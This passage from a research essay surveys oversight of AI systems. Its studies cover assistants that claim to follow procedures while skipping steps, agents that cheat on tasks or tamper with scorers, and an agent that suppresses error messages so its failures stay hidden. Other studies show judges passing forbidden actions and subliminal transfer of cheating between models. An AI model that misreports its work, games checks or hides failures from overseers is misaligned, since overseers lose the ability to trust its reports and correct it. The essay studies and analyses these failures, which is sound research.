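*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) works with the training signal instead. During training, the developers tell the model how good the current oversight is, from weak to strong. At deployment, they ask it to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. They hope the model will extend the trend beyond the best oversight it has experienced and use knowledge that its real evaluators lacked. But in the SmartVault, the trend from a careless viewer to a careful one could lead either to an evaluator who knows where the diamond is or to an extremely careful person who still has only the video.

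There is encouraging evidence that capable models' stated beliefs match the rest of their behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used many responses from a model to infer the belief that best explained them, one of the ways Christiano had suggested for ascribing beliefs. It then tested how well the model's answer to a single question, asking for a probability, could replace those responses. For the best models, this probability had over 90 per cent of the inferred belief's power to predict their other outputs. Weaker models' statements were significantly less informative, and their actions were much less consistent with any single belief.

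A consistent human simulator could also score well on this test, because its answers and choices might all reflect what a person would believe. The test would expose it only if some outputs depended on the hidden fact. The SmartVault's model produces such outputs, since it has to predict what the camera will show if someone picks up the fake and drops it.

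## Assistants that report steps they did not take

An auditor tells an AI assistant to open fifty files one at a time, without using scripts. The assistant agrees, then summarises all fifty with a single command. The auditor would immediately understand this shortcut if they saw it, unlike the SmartVault's obscure plans, but they see only the assistant's promise and a plausible summary.

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, measured how often this happens. Shin ran 2,031 sessions, nearly all with six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral's Small 24B. The software logged every tool the models used, so Shin could compare what they wrote with what they did. The *compliance gap* is the share of sessions in which a model says it is following the procedure, minus the share in which the log shows that it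 did. With the plainest wording of the request, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions but took the shortcut each time, a gap of 100 percentage points. None of the six models read the files individually in any of the 60 sessions with that wording.

Other procedures fared differently:

| Instruction | Average compliance | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% | 0%, 0% |
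| Find personal data, mask it, then analyse the file | 4% | 0%, 12% |
| Read three sources separately, compare them, then decide | 20% | 0%, 100% |
| Read a file and report on it before opening the next | 63% | 0%, 100% |
| Record a reason for each decision | 97% | 88%, 100% |

Shin's explanation is that human feedback training rewards what raters can see. They can see a list of reasons, but not whether the assistant masked the personal data before it started the analysis. The results fit this explanation, although Shin didn't vary how the models were trained. The convenience of the batch command can't fully explain the skipped steps, because the masking task had no such command and the models still skipped the masking in 96 per cent of sessions.

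Shin also removed the batch command for three of the models, and the share of files they read individually rose from 0 to 74.7 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini reached 100 per cent, but Llama reached only 24. At least two of the models could therefore follow the instruction. The test is weaker evidence of their willingness to follow it, because it removed the easiest alternative.

A user may not care how an assistant read the files if the summary is right. Shin replies that the law often requires a particular procedure, and masking is a good example: once the assistant has analysed the unmasked data, a perfect report doesn't undo the breach. (Shin also lists audit trails among the legal duties that models neglect, which is odd, since the models recorded their reasons 97 per cent of the time.)

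### How much the zero means

Shin is the paper's only author, and the six models are well behind those of late 2026. The headline figure of zero also depends on how the request is worded. The plainest version Shin gives is "check these files", which on its own does not forbid reading them in a batch. When the request said "do NOT batch read", four of the six models read between 90 and 100 per cent of the files individually, though Llama read 10 per cent and GPT-4o none. A single correction also fixed the behaviour in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it, so an auditor who notices the shortcut can usually correct it.

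Shin asked ten volunteers to classify 29 sessions as genuine, partial or false compliance, but excluded one who had information about the tools. The other nine saw only text, and their agreement was 0.130, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model had followed its instructions in 15 of the sessions, but the majority classified none of them as genuine.

The text may still have contained clues. The volunteers were not experts, and a reader who distrusted every assistant would also miss all 15. Six AI models did the same task and averaged between 40 and 53 per cent correct, with a best score of 60. They did little or no better than a judge that answered "genuine" every time, which would have scored 52 per cent. Shin instead compares them with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing among three categories.

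Shin also offers a theorem that nobody, human or AI, can detect the gap from text alone. It uses the data processing inequality, a result in information theory: no analysis of a text can extract information that the text doesn't contain. Write *B* for the assistant's behaviour and *Y* for its text. Shin divides *B* into the part that the text predicts, $E[B \mid Y]$, and a remainder,

$$D = B - E[B \mid Y]$$

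The theorem concerns only *D*, the part of the behaviour that the text doesn't predict, so it can't be used to work out how large that part is. It also assumes that *D* is statistically independent of the text, which is far too strong an assumption for a yes-or-no question. Let *B* be 1 if the assistant opened the files individually and 0 if not. Suppose *B* is 1 in 90 per cent of sessions whose summaries mention a detail from every file, and in 10 per cent of other sessions. *D* is then 0.1 or −0.9 for the detailed summaries and 0.9 or −0.1 for the others, so it isn't independent of the text. Unless the text settles the question completely, *D* can be independent of it only if every text gives the same probability, which amounts to assuming from the start that the text has no clues. Yet a reader who looked for the details in this example would be right nine times in ten.

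A second theorem, that the gap is inevitable when training rewards only text, has a similar weakness. The proof shows that two assistants can write the same words and earn the same reward while behaving differently, as with the two identical paintings. The theorem also needs the premise that a model with this freedom will behave in whichever way is easier, which is a plausible observation about models but not a mathematical result.

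### Cheating by models from 2026

There is evidence from much newer models, although most of it concerns cheating in general. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports on five frontier models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. (Some developers now train models specifically to make honest reports of this kind.)

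Counting cheats requires judging outputs, and Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at it. Efroni plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when a model uses one. This makes the count reliable for the planted loopholes, but the method can't detect cheats that nobody anticipated.

The broadest recent comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Gray Swan has published results for 20 models. The rates below for the Claude models,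 Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

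The worst model in this table cheated almost eighty times as often as the best, so modern agents don't inevitably cheat often. The low rates are encouraging, but they cover only 25 scenarios and the kinds of cheating that Gray Swan knew to look for.

They also don't measure false reports directly. An agent that cheated and said so would still count, and an agent can mislead its overseer without saying anything false. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report, so an overseer who checked only the free space would have thought the agent had succeeded.

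Telling agents what the overseer checks can be enough to prompt cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. On a new problem with no earlier submissions to copy, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat did it again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen an empty record. The agents changed their behaviour without any retraining between rounds, after only seeing what the check accepted.

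### What ratings reward when the evaluator sees only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when developers train on such judgements. It assumes the agent sees everything and the evaluator sees only part of it, such as a log file. The evaluator rates the session based on what they believe probably happened.

Let *J* be the average real value of an agent's sessions and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average value that the evaluator believes they have. Human feedback training pushes up $J_{\text{obs}}$. In some sessions the evaluator overestimates the value and in others underestimates it. If $\bar{E}^+$ is the average overestimate and $\bar{E}^-$ the average underestimate, counting zero whenever there is no error in that direction, then

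$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

An agent can therefore improve its ratings without improving its work, by increasing $\bar{E}^+$ or reducing $\bar{E}^-$. Lang and colleagues define a failure for each, comparing the trained agent with the best possible one:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the evaluator overestimates the trained agent more, and its ratings are higher.
- **Overjustification:** the evaluator underestimates the trained agent less, but its work is worth less. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole of a weekly meeting proving how much they did last week, and leaves no time to plan the next.

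If training finds an agent that gets the highest possible ratings but isn't the best, and the best agent gets lower ratings, then the trained agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. The trained agent has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower *J* than the best agent, so by the equation its $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$ must be higher too. This means that $\bar{E}^+$ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or $\bar{E}^-$ is lower, which is overjustification, or both.

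In the paper's main example, an agent has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips, and an evaluator reads the log. The agent can add a short instruction that suppresses error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failed attempt or never tried.

Suppose a working installation is worth 10, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. The attempt succeeds half the time, and an evaluator who sees a silent log thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a hidden failure. The evaluator then rates a silent log at 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 0 = −3, which is better than the −5 for a visible failure. The middle columns below give the averages. The last two columns repeat the calculation for an installation that succeeds only 10 per cent of the time and an evaluator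 who is 90 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure.

| What the agent does | Easier task: real value | Easier task, trusting evaluator: rating | Harder task: real value | Harder task, suspicious evaluator: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any errors | **2.5** | 2.5 | −3.5 | **−3.5** |
| Tries, and hides any errors | 2.0 | **3.5** | −4.4 | −3.9 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −3.0 | **0** | −5.4 |

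On the easier task, the agent should attempt the task and leave its errors visible, but it gets a higher rating by hiding them, which is called deceptive inflation. The evaluator can remove this incentive by being more suspicious of silent logs. With these numbers, a silent log is rated lower than a visible failure once the evaluator is more than five-sixths sure that silence means a hidden failure.

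But suspicion also penalises agents that were right not to try. On the harder task, the best choice is to leave the installation alone, and the suspicious evaluator rates that lowest. It gives its highest rating to an agent that makes a bad attempt and displays the errors to prove it hid nothing, a behaviour called overjustification. No single level of suspicion suits both tasks, because the evaluator is guessing at something the log doesn't record.

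These are tiny examples with a simulated evaluator, and the theorem describes the highest-rated behaviour after unlimited feedback, which real training may never reach. The evaluator's beliefs also stay fixed. An evaluator who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how often this agent hides failures would give the right ratings on average, but Lang and colleagues consider such an evaluator unrealistic.

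### Crediting what the evaluator thought had happened

If developers know what the evaluator can see and believes, they can account for this in training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard training chose the wrong action. The adjusted method found the best action in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent has suppressed error messages, so no rating could show how much the user valued each kind of success.

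Lang and Forré (2025) develop the idea further in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, starting from a well-known failure. Evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped in front of the ball, and from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding it. The evaluators approved, so training rewarded the hand for stopping there without grasping the ball.

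Lang and Forré would attribute the approval to what the evaluators thought they saw. If the evaluators gave 10 to a video in which they believed the hand had grasped the ball, then grasping is worth 10, and the rating is not evidence that they value hovering. Lang and Forré describe behaviour by a list of features, such as "grasps the ball", and assume that people value a session by adding up the values of its features. If the evaluators' beliefs vary enough from one video to another, their ratings determine the value of every feature that matters.

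This corrects what the developers learn about people's wishes, but they still need a way to determine what the agent did, because they can't reward grasping without knowing when the hand grasps. With the robot, they can get that from the simulator. With the two identical paintings, they would learn that the evaluator values originality, which they presumably knew, but not which painting is the copy. The method also needs a good model of the evaluators' beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest adapting large AI models to approximate one, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

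### What a judge can tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) states the underlying limit in a very general form. All the cases that a judge might face can be sorted into groups, with two cases in the same group if the judge can't tell them apart. This sorting is the judge's *partition*. Because the cases in a group look the same to the judge, they must all get the same verdict.

Suppose three assistants summarise the fifty files. Anna's assistant opens them one by one and writes a correct summary. Ben's processes them in a batch and writes the same summary. Carla's also uses a batch, but its summary has a mistake. A judge who reads only the final answers may separate Carla's session from the others but must give Anna's and Ben's the same verdict. A judge who reads only the tool logs can separate only Anna's session from the other two. Together, the two judges can tell all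 three sessions apart.

Mahran proves that an additional monitor sharpens an evaluation only if it separates two cases that no existing monitor separates. A second judge of final answers, however capable, won't distinguish Anna's session from Ben's. Mahran's result is a firmer version of the idea behind Shin's theorem because it allows for cases where the texts do differ.

The theory treats telling cases apart as all or nothing, so it can't be used to predict how much a given piece of information will improve a judge that is sometimes right. Mahran also acknowledges that a judge able to tell two cases apart may still reach the wrong verdict. Im (2026) gives an example in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, which recorded every database change that agents made during 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. In one conversation, a customer asks to cancel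 a reservation that the airline's policy doesn't allow anyone to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, the conversation ends politely, and the AI judge passes it.

Human annotators confirmed 11 forbidden changes of this kind in the 120 conversations they labelled. The AI judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the version, even when it had the policy document or the full transcript. A judge using a stronger model passed six. It caught all 11 when it had the policy document, but it also failed most of the conversations the agent had handled correctly.

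A simple rule caught all 11 without using a model, by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the database recorded one. Eleven cases are few, and the rule relied on information a real company would often lack, because the benchmark specifies in advance which requests should lead to a change. The main judge gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time when given a conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which is based on the final database, only 56.2 per cent of the time.

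### The same judge with and without the source material

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how much difference the missing information makes by giving the same AI judge the same outputs with and without the material that the outputs had to follow.

In one example, a user asks for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieves three passages and replies that they don't contain the answer. The judge found nothing wrong in three separate runs when it saw only this reply, since a careful assistant should admit when it doesn't know something. It flagged the reply when it was also shown the passages, because the first one gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

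Kumar and colleagues compared three judges on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of labelled claims. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Each judge's score was the average of the share of faulty items it flagged and the share of sound items it left alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the sources, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. A judge can't check a claim against a passage it hasn't seen, and using a more expensive judge recovered little of the accuracy lost without the sources.

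With only the most relevant 11 per cent of the source, the judges found 98 per cent as many errors as with all of it. Their false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per sound answer when they had a plausible but wrong document of the same length.

Kumar and colleagues then let a model revise its work using the judge's comments. The task was to follow a set of checkable instructions that the judge had not seen. The share of instructions the model followed fell from 84 to 70 per cent. Telling the model to revise without any comments raised the share to 87 per cent, and giving it an accurate list of its failures raised it to 90. The judge's comments did nearly as much damage in an exploratory version where the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed constraints. The model was revising within a single task, not being trained, but its work still got worse when it tried to satisfy a judge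 that lacked the relevant information.

The researchers work for a company, Hosho, and most of their more precise predictions failed. Of the 81 they wrote down beforehand and tested, 32 met the standard they had set, and 50 had results in the predicted direction. The comparison with and without sources doesn't depend on the theory behind those predictions.

Source material helps a judge decide whether an answer is right. A judge with all fifty files would find the mistake in Carla's summary but would still give Anna's and Ben's the same score. To find out which assistant had opened the files individually, the judge would need a record of what each of them did.

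## Copying outputs without what lay behind them

If overseers can't tell honest work from dishonest, a developer could train a model to copy good examples instead of scoring its outputs. But the examples show only finished work, so the model may learn to write similar answers without acquiring whatever made the originals reliable.

### A judge that understands only grammar

Taylor and colleagues considered imitation as a general goal for AI, meaning that the AI does what a trusted person would have done given time to think. The hard part is measuring how close an imitation comes. In their example, the judge B can assess grammar but not content, so the imitator A can learn only grammar from it.

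Suppose B notices a single feature *g* of an answer. The feature appears with frequency *h*(*g*) in the person's answers and *a*(*g*) in A's. If B sees equally many of each, its best estimate of the probability that the person wrote an answer with that feature is

$$\frac{h(g)}{h(g)+a(g)}$$

Once *a*(*g*) equals *h*(*g*), the estimate is always one half, and A gains nothing by changing anything else. If the person makes a grammatical slip in 2 per cent of answers, A fools B completely by making slips at the same rate, even if it writes that water boils at 40 °C.

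A stronger B would reject 40 °C, but B has to notice when any quality the developers care about is missing. To check that an analysis is original, B would have to search the library, so it has the same problem as the overseer. Taylor and colleagues also doubted that imitation would extend to very difficult work. To copy an engineer designing a new jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than engineering.

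Most imitation learning doesn't use a judge. It trains the model to give the person's recorded answer a higher probability, so a model that says 40 where the person wrote 100 scores worse. The content of the answer therefore affects the score, but the model can reproduce the answer without having the person's reasons for it.

### Forty answers from somebody else's notes

Suppose a person uses notes to answer 100 questions correctly, and a model that already knows 60 of the answers is trained to copy all 100. Copying those 60 teaches the model to state what it knows, but copying the other 40 teaches it to give a definite answer even when it doesn't know. It will then answer 100 new questions of the same kind, all in the same confident tone. If it knows 60 of the new answers and one in ten of its guesses is right, 64 answers will be true and 36 false.

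The person could have prevented this by writing "I don't know" 40 times, but they have no list of what the model knows. An inspector would find no fault in the training set either, because it contains 100 correct answers.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk, summarised by The Decoder, that training can teach a model to give false answers. One of his examples is training a model to answer *Solo* when asked for the name of the *Star Wars* spin-off film about Han Solo. If the answer was in its earlier training data, the model learns to use its knowledge. Otherwise it learns to make things up. Schulman predicted the same problem with distillation, because a small model trained to copy ChatGPT's answers learns to answer as readily as ChatGPT without having as many facts.

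Leo Gao had made a more general version of the argument in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021). Let *x* be what both the person and the model can see, and *z* what only the person can see. The closest the model can come to the person's behaviour is the average over everything *z* might have been:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(\text{answer} \mid x, z)$$

This amounts to guessing *z* and then acting as confidently as someone who had seen it. For example, suppose a clerk tells customers when their parcels will arrive by reading the day off a screen. Half arrive on Tuesday, 30 per cent on Wednesday and 20 per cent on Thursday. A model that copies the clerk without seeing the screen will name the days in those proportions. It will be right 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38 per cent of the time, and it will never express uncertainty, because the clerk never did. Gao's main worry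 was that developers get no sign that they forgot to supply the screen.

The opposite mismatch is usually less dangerous. A model that is better than its demonstrator at mental arithmetic will still use a calculator as often as the demonstrator did, which wastes effort and hides its ability.

### Testing the account

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested a version of this idea on PaLM 2-S, an old Google model. Before training, they had the model answer each question 170 times, using ten different sets of worked examples. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then trained the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

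The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. After 5 to 10 passes through the data it did best on new questions. By then it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, which had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned everything and did worse. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to its accuracy on new questions, in per cent:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

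Here *k* is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and *u* is the share made up of unknown examples that it has learned. In the notes example, learning the 60 familiar answers would give an accuracy of about 41.3 per cent, and learning the other 40 as well would lower it to about 38.0 per cent.

In the most extreme case, the model trained only on facts it did not know until it had learned them all. Afterwards it correctly answered 55.8 per cent of a group of questions it had always got right before.

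This only partly confirms Schulman's account, because the accuracy measure doesn't distinguish hesitant mistakes from confident ones, and the training mainly damaged the model's use of facts it already had. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises a finding by Kang and colleagues that bears more directly on the 40 questions. When a trained model is asked a question it can't answer, it imitates the responses it saw in training to other questions it couldn't answer. If those responses were confident, it will answer confidently despite not knowing the answer. Sun and colleagues found that learning a new fact also makes a model more likely to use the words of the answer in unrelated contexts.

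Developers can stop training early or remove the unknown examples. Gekhman and colleagues found that removing them greatly reduced the risk without lowering accuracy, but developers first have to find out what the model knows.

Schulman proposed adding examples that express uncertainty, then using rewards to teach the model when to express it. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −2. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model is more than two-thirds sure. This is an advantage of reward over imitation, but it requires an overseer who can recognise wrong answers. Schulman acknowledged that human raters tend to approve what sounds right.

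Badly designed scores also encourage guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that developers penalise "I don't know" as heavily as an error, so even a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right is worth making. It also argues that the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, encourages false statements before anyone has demonstrated how to answer questions. The demonstrator's notes are therefore only one of several causes of false answers.

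### Brake lights and other misleading clues

A copy can also rely on the wrong clue, a failure known as *causal confusion*. The course notes *Behavioral Cloning* give the example of a car whose camera view includes a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A system that learns from recordings of a human driver may treat the light as the reason for braking and ignore the obstacle ahead.

If the driver brakes for 20 frames of video at a time and the light appears one frame late, the rule "brake if the light is on" correctly predicts 19 of the 20. The rule scores well on the recordings, but a car following it on the road would never start to brake, because the light comes on only after the car brakes.

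Language models can make a similar mistake about their own words. In the clerk's records, whenever the clerk wrote "Tuesday", the parcel was due on Tuesday. The model copying the clerk only guesses, and when it says Tuesday it is right half the time. But if it treats its own message as it would treat the clerk's, it will become certain about Tuesday and may tell the customer to stay at home that day. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) calls this a delusion, in which the agent mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task.

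Ortega and colleagues recommend that a model treat its past actions as choices, which reveal nothing about hidden facts, and learn only from what happens next. This requires knowing what causes what. The problem doesn't arise when the demonstrator had no hidden information, and Ortega and colleagues thought self-delusion would not significantly affect many practical tasks.

### Lists of numbers that pass on a love of owls

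A copy may also acquire something that nobody can see in the examples. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love owls, then ask it to continue short lists of numbers such as 192, 437, 362. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. They then train a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining replies, without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

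The effect depends heavily on how the student trains. Feng and colleagues had students copy 25,800 lists from a teacher that loved cats. A student that could adjust all its weights named the cat 3 per cent of the time. Another student used a *low-rank adapter*, a common and cheap method that freezes the original weights and learns a small, simple correction to them. With the simplest possible correction, it named the cat 87 per cent of the time. (This is close to a best case, because Feng and colleagues chose the training speed that produced the strongest preference in each student.)

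In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile by-product of LoRA adapters. In one of their tests, a student model answered "wolf" 50.4 per cent of the time when it received the same system prompt as in training, which told it that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Without that prompt, it answered "wolf" 12.9 per cent of the time, close to the 8.9 per cent before training.

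It is fair to call the effect fragile, but "artifact" now looks too strong. Feng and colleagues found that full training can also transfer the preference, though it needs far more examples. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect in a small model without an adapter. In any case, developers routinely use adapters.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that skills and bad habits can pass from one model to another, as well as harmless preferences such as a fondness for owls. The researchers trained a teacher model to count letters, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests. A student model trained to copy those answers improved at letter counting from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent, while one trained to copy an ordinary model's answers to the same requests stayed at 26.6 per cent. When training adjusted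 only part of both models' weights, the student reached 59.8 per cent.

In another experiment, the teacher always tried to cheat at a chess game it could win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. Students that copied its lists of numbers tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. The students also received the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens at each step, so they learned from more than the visible numbers. An overseer who read the lists would still have found nothing about chess in them.

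### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. If a student model starts with the same weights as its teacher, then under suitable conditions, training it on the teacher's outputs moves it toward the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

A simplified version takes a few lines. Treat a model's weights as a long list of numbers and suppose its output is a single number. A small change *d* to the starting weights produced the teacher. For some prompt, let *g* list how much the output changes per unit of change in each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the starting model's by about *g* · *d*, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

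$$s = \eta\,(g \cdot d)\,g$$

where *η* is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

$$s \cdot d = \eta\,(g \cdot d)^2 \ge 0$$

A square is never negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher. If *d* was a small training step towards naming owls, then *s* also makes owls more likely, or at worst has no effect, even though the prompt concerned only numbers. If the student started from different weights, the gap between the two outputs is no longer *g* · *d*, and the guarantee doesn't hold.

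The theorem covers very small changes and doesn't predict how strong the effect will be. Most experiments also give the teacher its preference through an instruction, without changing its weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank and colleagues (2026) propose that the instruction in these experiments acts much like a fixed *steering vector*, a pattern added to the model's internal activity, and that training builds a similar pattern into the student's weights.

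Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang and colleagues looked for weaker effects in many pairs of small models that differed in known ways. For each pair, they counted the students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did. The gains below are medians for those students only.

| What student and teacher had in common | Students that beat every control | Median gain, in percentage points |
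|---|---|---|
| Everything: the same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| The same initial random weights, but training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| The same order of data, but different initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither the initial weights nor the order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can occur without a shared starting model, but it is then usually tiny. The largest exception was a gain of 61.1 points between models with different initial weights and data order.

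### What filters and readers miss

The filter in the owl experiment removes every word, so a reader would find nothing to object to. Tang and colleagues found part of the signal in how often the teacher used each number. They replaced every number in the lists with one drawn at random according to those frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in the order. Between 40 and 92 per cent of the effect survived in one family of small models, and between 5 and 36 per cent in another. A statistician could measure such frequencies but could not tell from them that the lists carry a preference for owls.

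Readers have a better chance of spotting a hidden preference in ordinary text. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher model that prefers, for example, the United Kingdom answers everyday requests. An AI judge that has been told the preference removes every answer in which it detects even a subtle sign of it. Student models trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference. But Feng and colleagues report that later investigations found faint traces of the preference in those answers, and that people and AI judges could often identify these traces.

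Developers can test the student instead of reading the data, but they have to ask the right question. Many of Feng and colleagues' students replied "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet put the teacher's animal into their stories. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) used 30 favourite colours and found that a student may shift towards a colour similar to the teacher's, sometimes more than towards the teacher's own. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), preventive methods such as adding the teacher's instruction to the student's training examples also require developers to know the trait in advance.

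A list of numbers from an owl-loving teacher model would have exactly the same effect on a given student as an identical list from a random number generator, so the list's origin makes no difference in itself. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed models' favourite animals without using a teacher. They trained the models on random numbers and chose which numbers to exclude from the training calculation. The numbers that worked best differed from one model to another.

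The hidden trait depends on the data and the student together. This makes it unlike originality, which two identical pictures need not share. An overseer could in principle find the trait by training a student on the data and testing it for everything that matters. Nobody can test that thoroughly, so knowing which model produced the data is the best available warning.

### Is copying still safer than reward?

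Defenders of imitation can accept all this and reply that it at least gives a model no incentive to search for outputs that fool the judge. Suppose one in a thousand of a demonstrator's essays is plagiarised, and the judge scores those essays 1 point higher than honest ones. A faithful copy would plagiarise about one essay in a thousand, while an agent that maximises its score would plagiarise every time.

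Developers often combine the two methods by rewarding the agent but penalising it for straying from the behaviour it copied. If the penalty has strength *β*, the best strategy multiplies the original probability of each output by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where *r* is the output's reward. With *β* = 0.1, the extra point of reward multiplies the odds of plagiarism over honest work by about 22,000, so the agent plagiarises 96 per cent of its essays. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* argues that such penalties can't guarantee good behaviour, because an imitator that is unsure what a trusted person would do assigns some probability to bad actions, which the rewarded agent can exploit.

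Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an AI trained to copy people probably won't cause human extinction. No person has ever taken total control of humanity, and very few who did would accept its extinction, so a system that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano largely agrees, saying that a copy won't devise an elaborate plan to take over the world unless the person would. But he objects that machines can't match people exactly. A robot learning to stack blocks may lack the person's dexterity, and it is unclear whether it would imitate the person more closely by trying and dropping the blocks or by not trying.

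David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* raises another worry. People plan, so a good copy of their decisions may contain a planner, which might have goals of its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related argument, in which a part of the copy directs its attention to predict people accurately, and seizes resources to predict them better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's actions have only ever affected the computation it belongs to. The simplest model of what those actions do therefore leaves out the rest of the world, so the part would have no reason to seize resources.

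That is plausible, but the conclusion is about extinction, and a copy can bluff about 40 questions without a hidden planner. The argument also assumes that the demonstrators are human. In distillation the demonstrator is another model, and if that model cheats at chess, a perfect copy of it will too.

Some forms of imitation still create an incentive to fool a judge. In Taylor and colleagues' version, A is rewarded for fooling B. Choosing the examples can have a similar effect. Suppose one in a thousand of the demonstrator's essays is plagiarised, and developers have it write a thousand essays on each topic and keep only the one that the overseer rates highest. If a plagiarised essay wins whenever there is one, about 63 per cent of the chosen essays will be plagiarised, and so will about 63 per cent of the essays by a student trained to imitate them. The developers have inadvertently searched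 for essays that fool the overseer, even though the student never did.

Imitation is therefore safer in one respect, as long as nobody selected the examples using a score that can be gamed. Reward is better for teaching a model to admit ignorance, if the overseer can check the answers. But reward doesn't protect against hidden traits. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a judge's hidden trait from the judge's scores alone.

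*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* favours an imitator that asks for help whenever it is unsure what the person would do. It would ask about the 40 questions, because nothing it knows indicates how the person would answer. It would have no reason to ask about plagiarism if it had learned to plagiarise from consistent examples. So far the method takes too much computation to use without approximations.

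## Rewarding disclosure and penalising concealment

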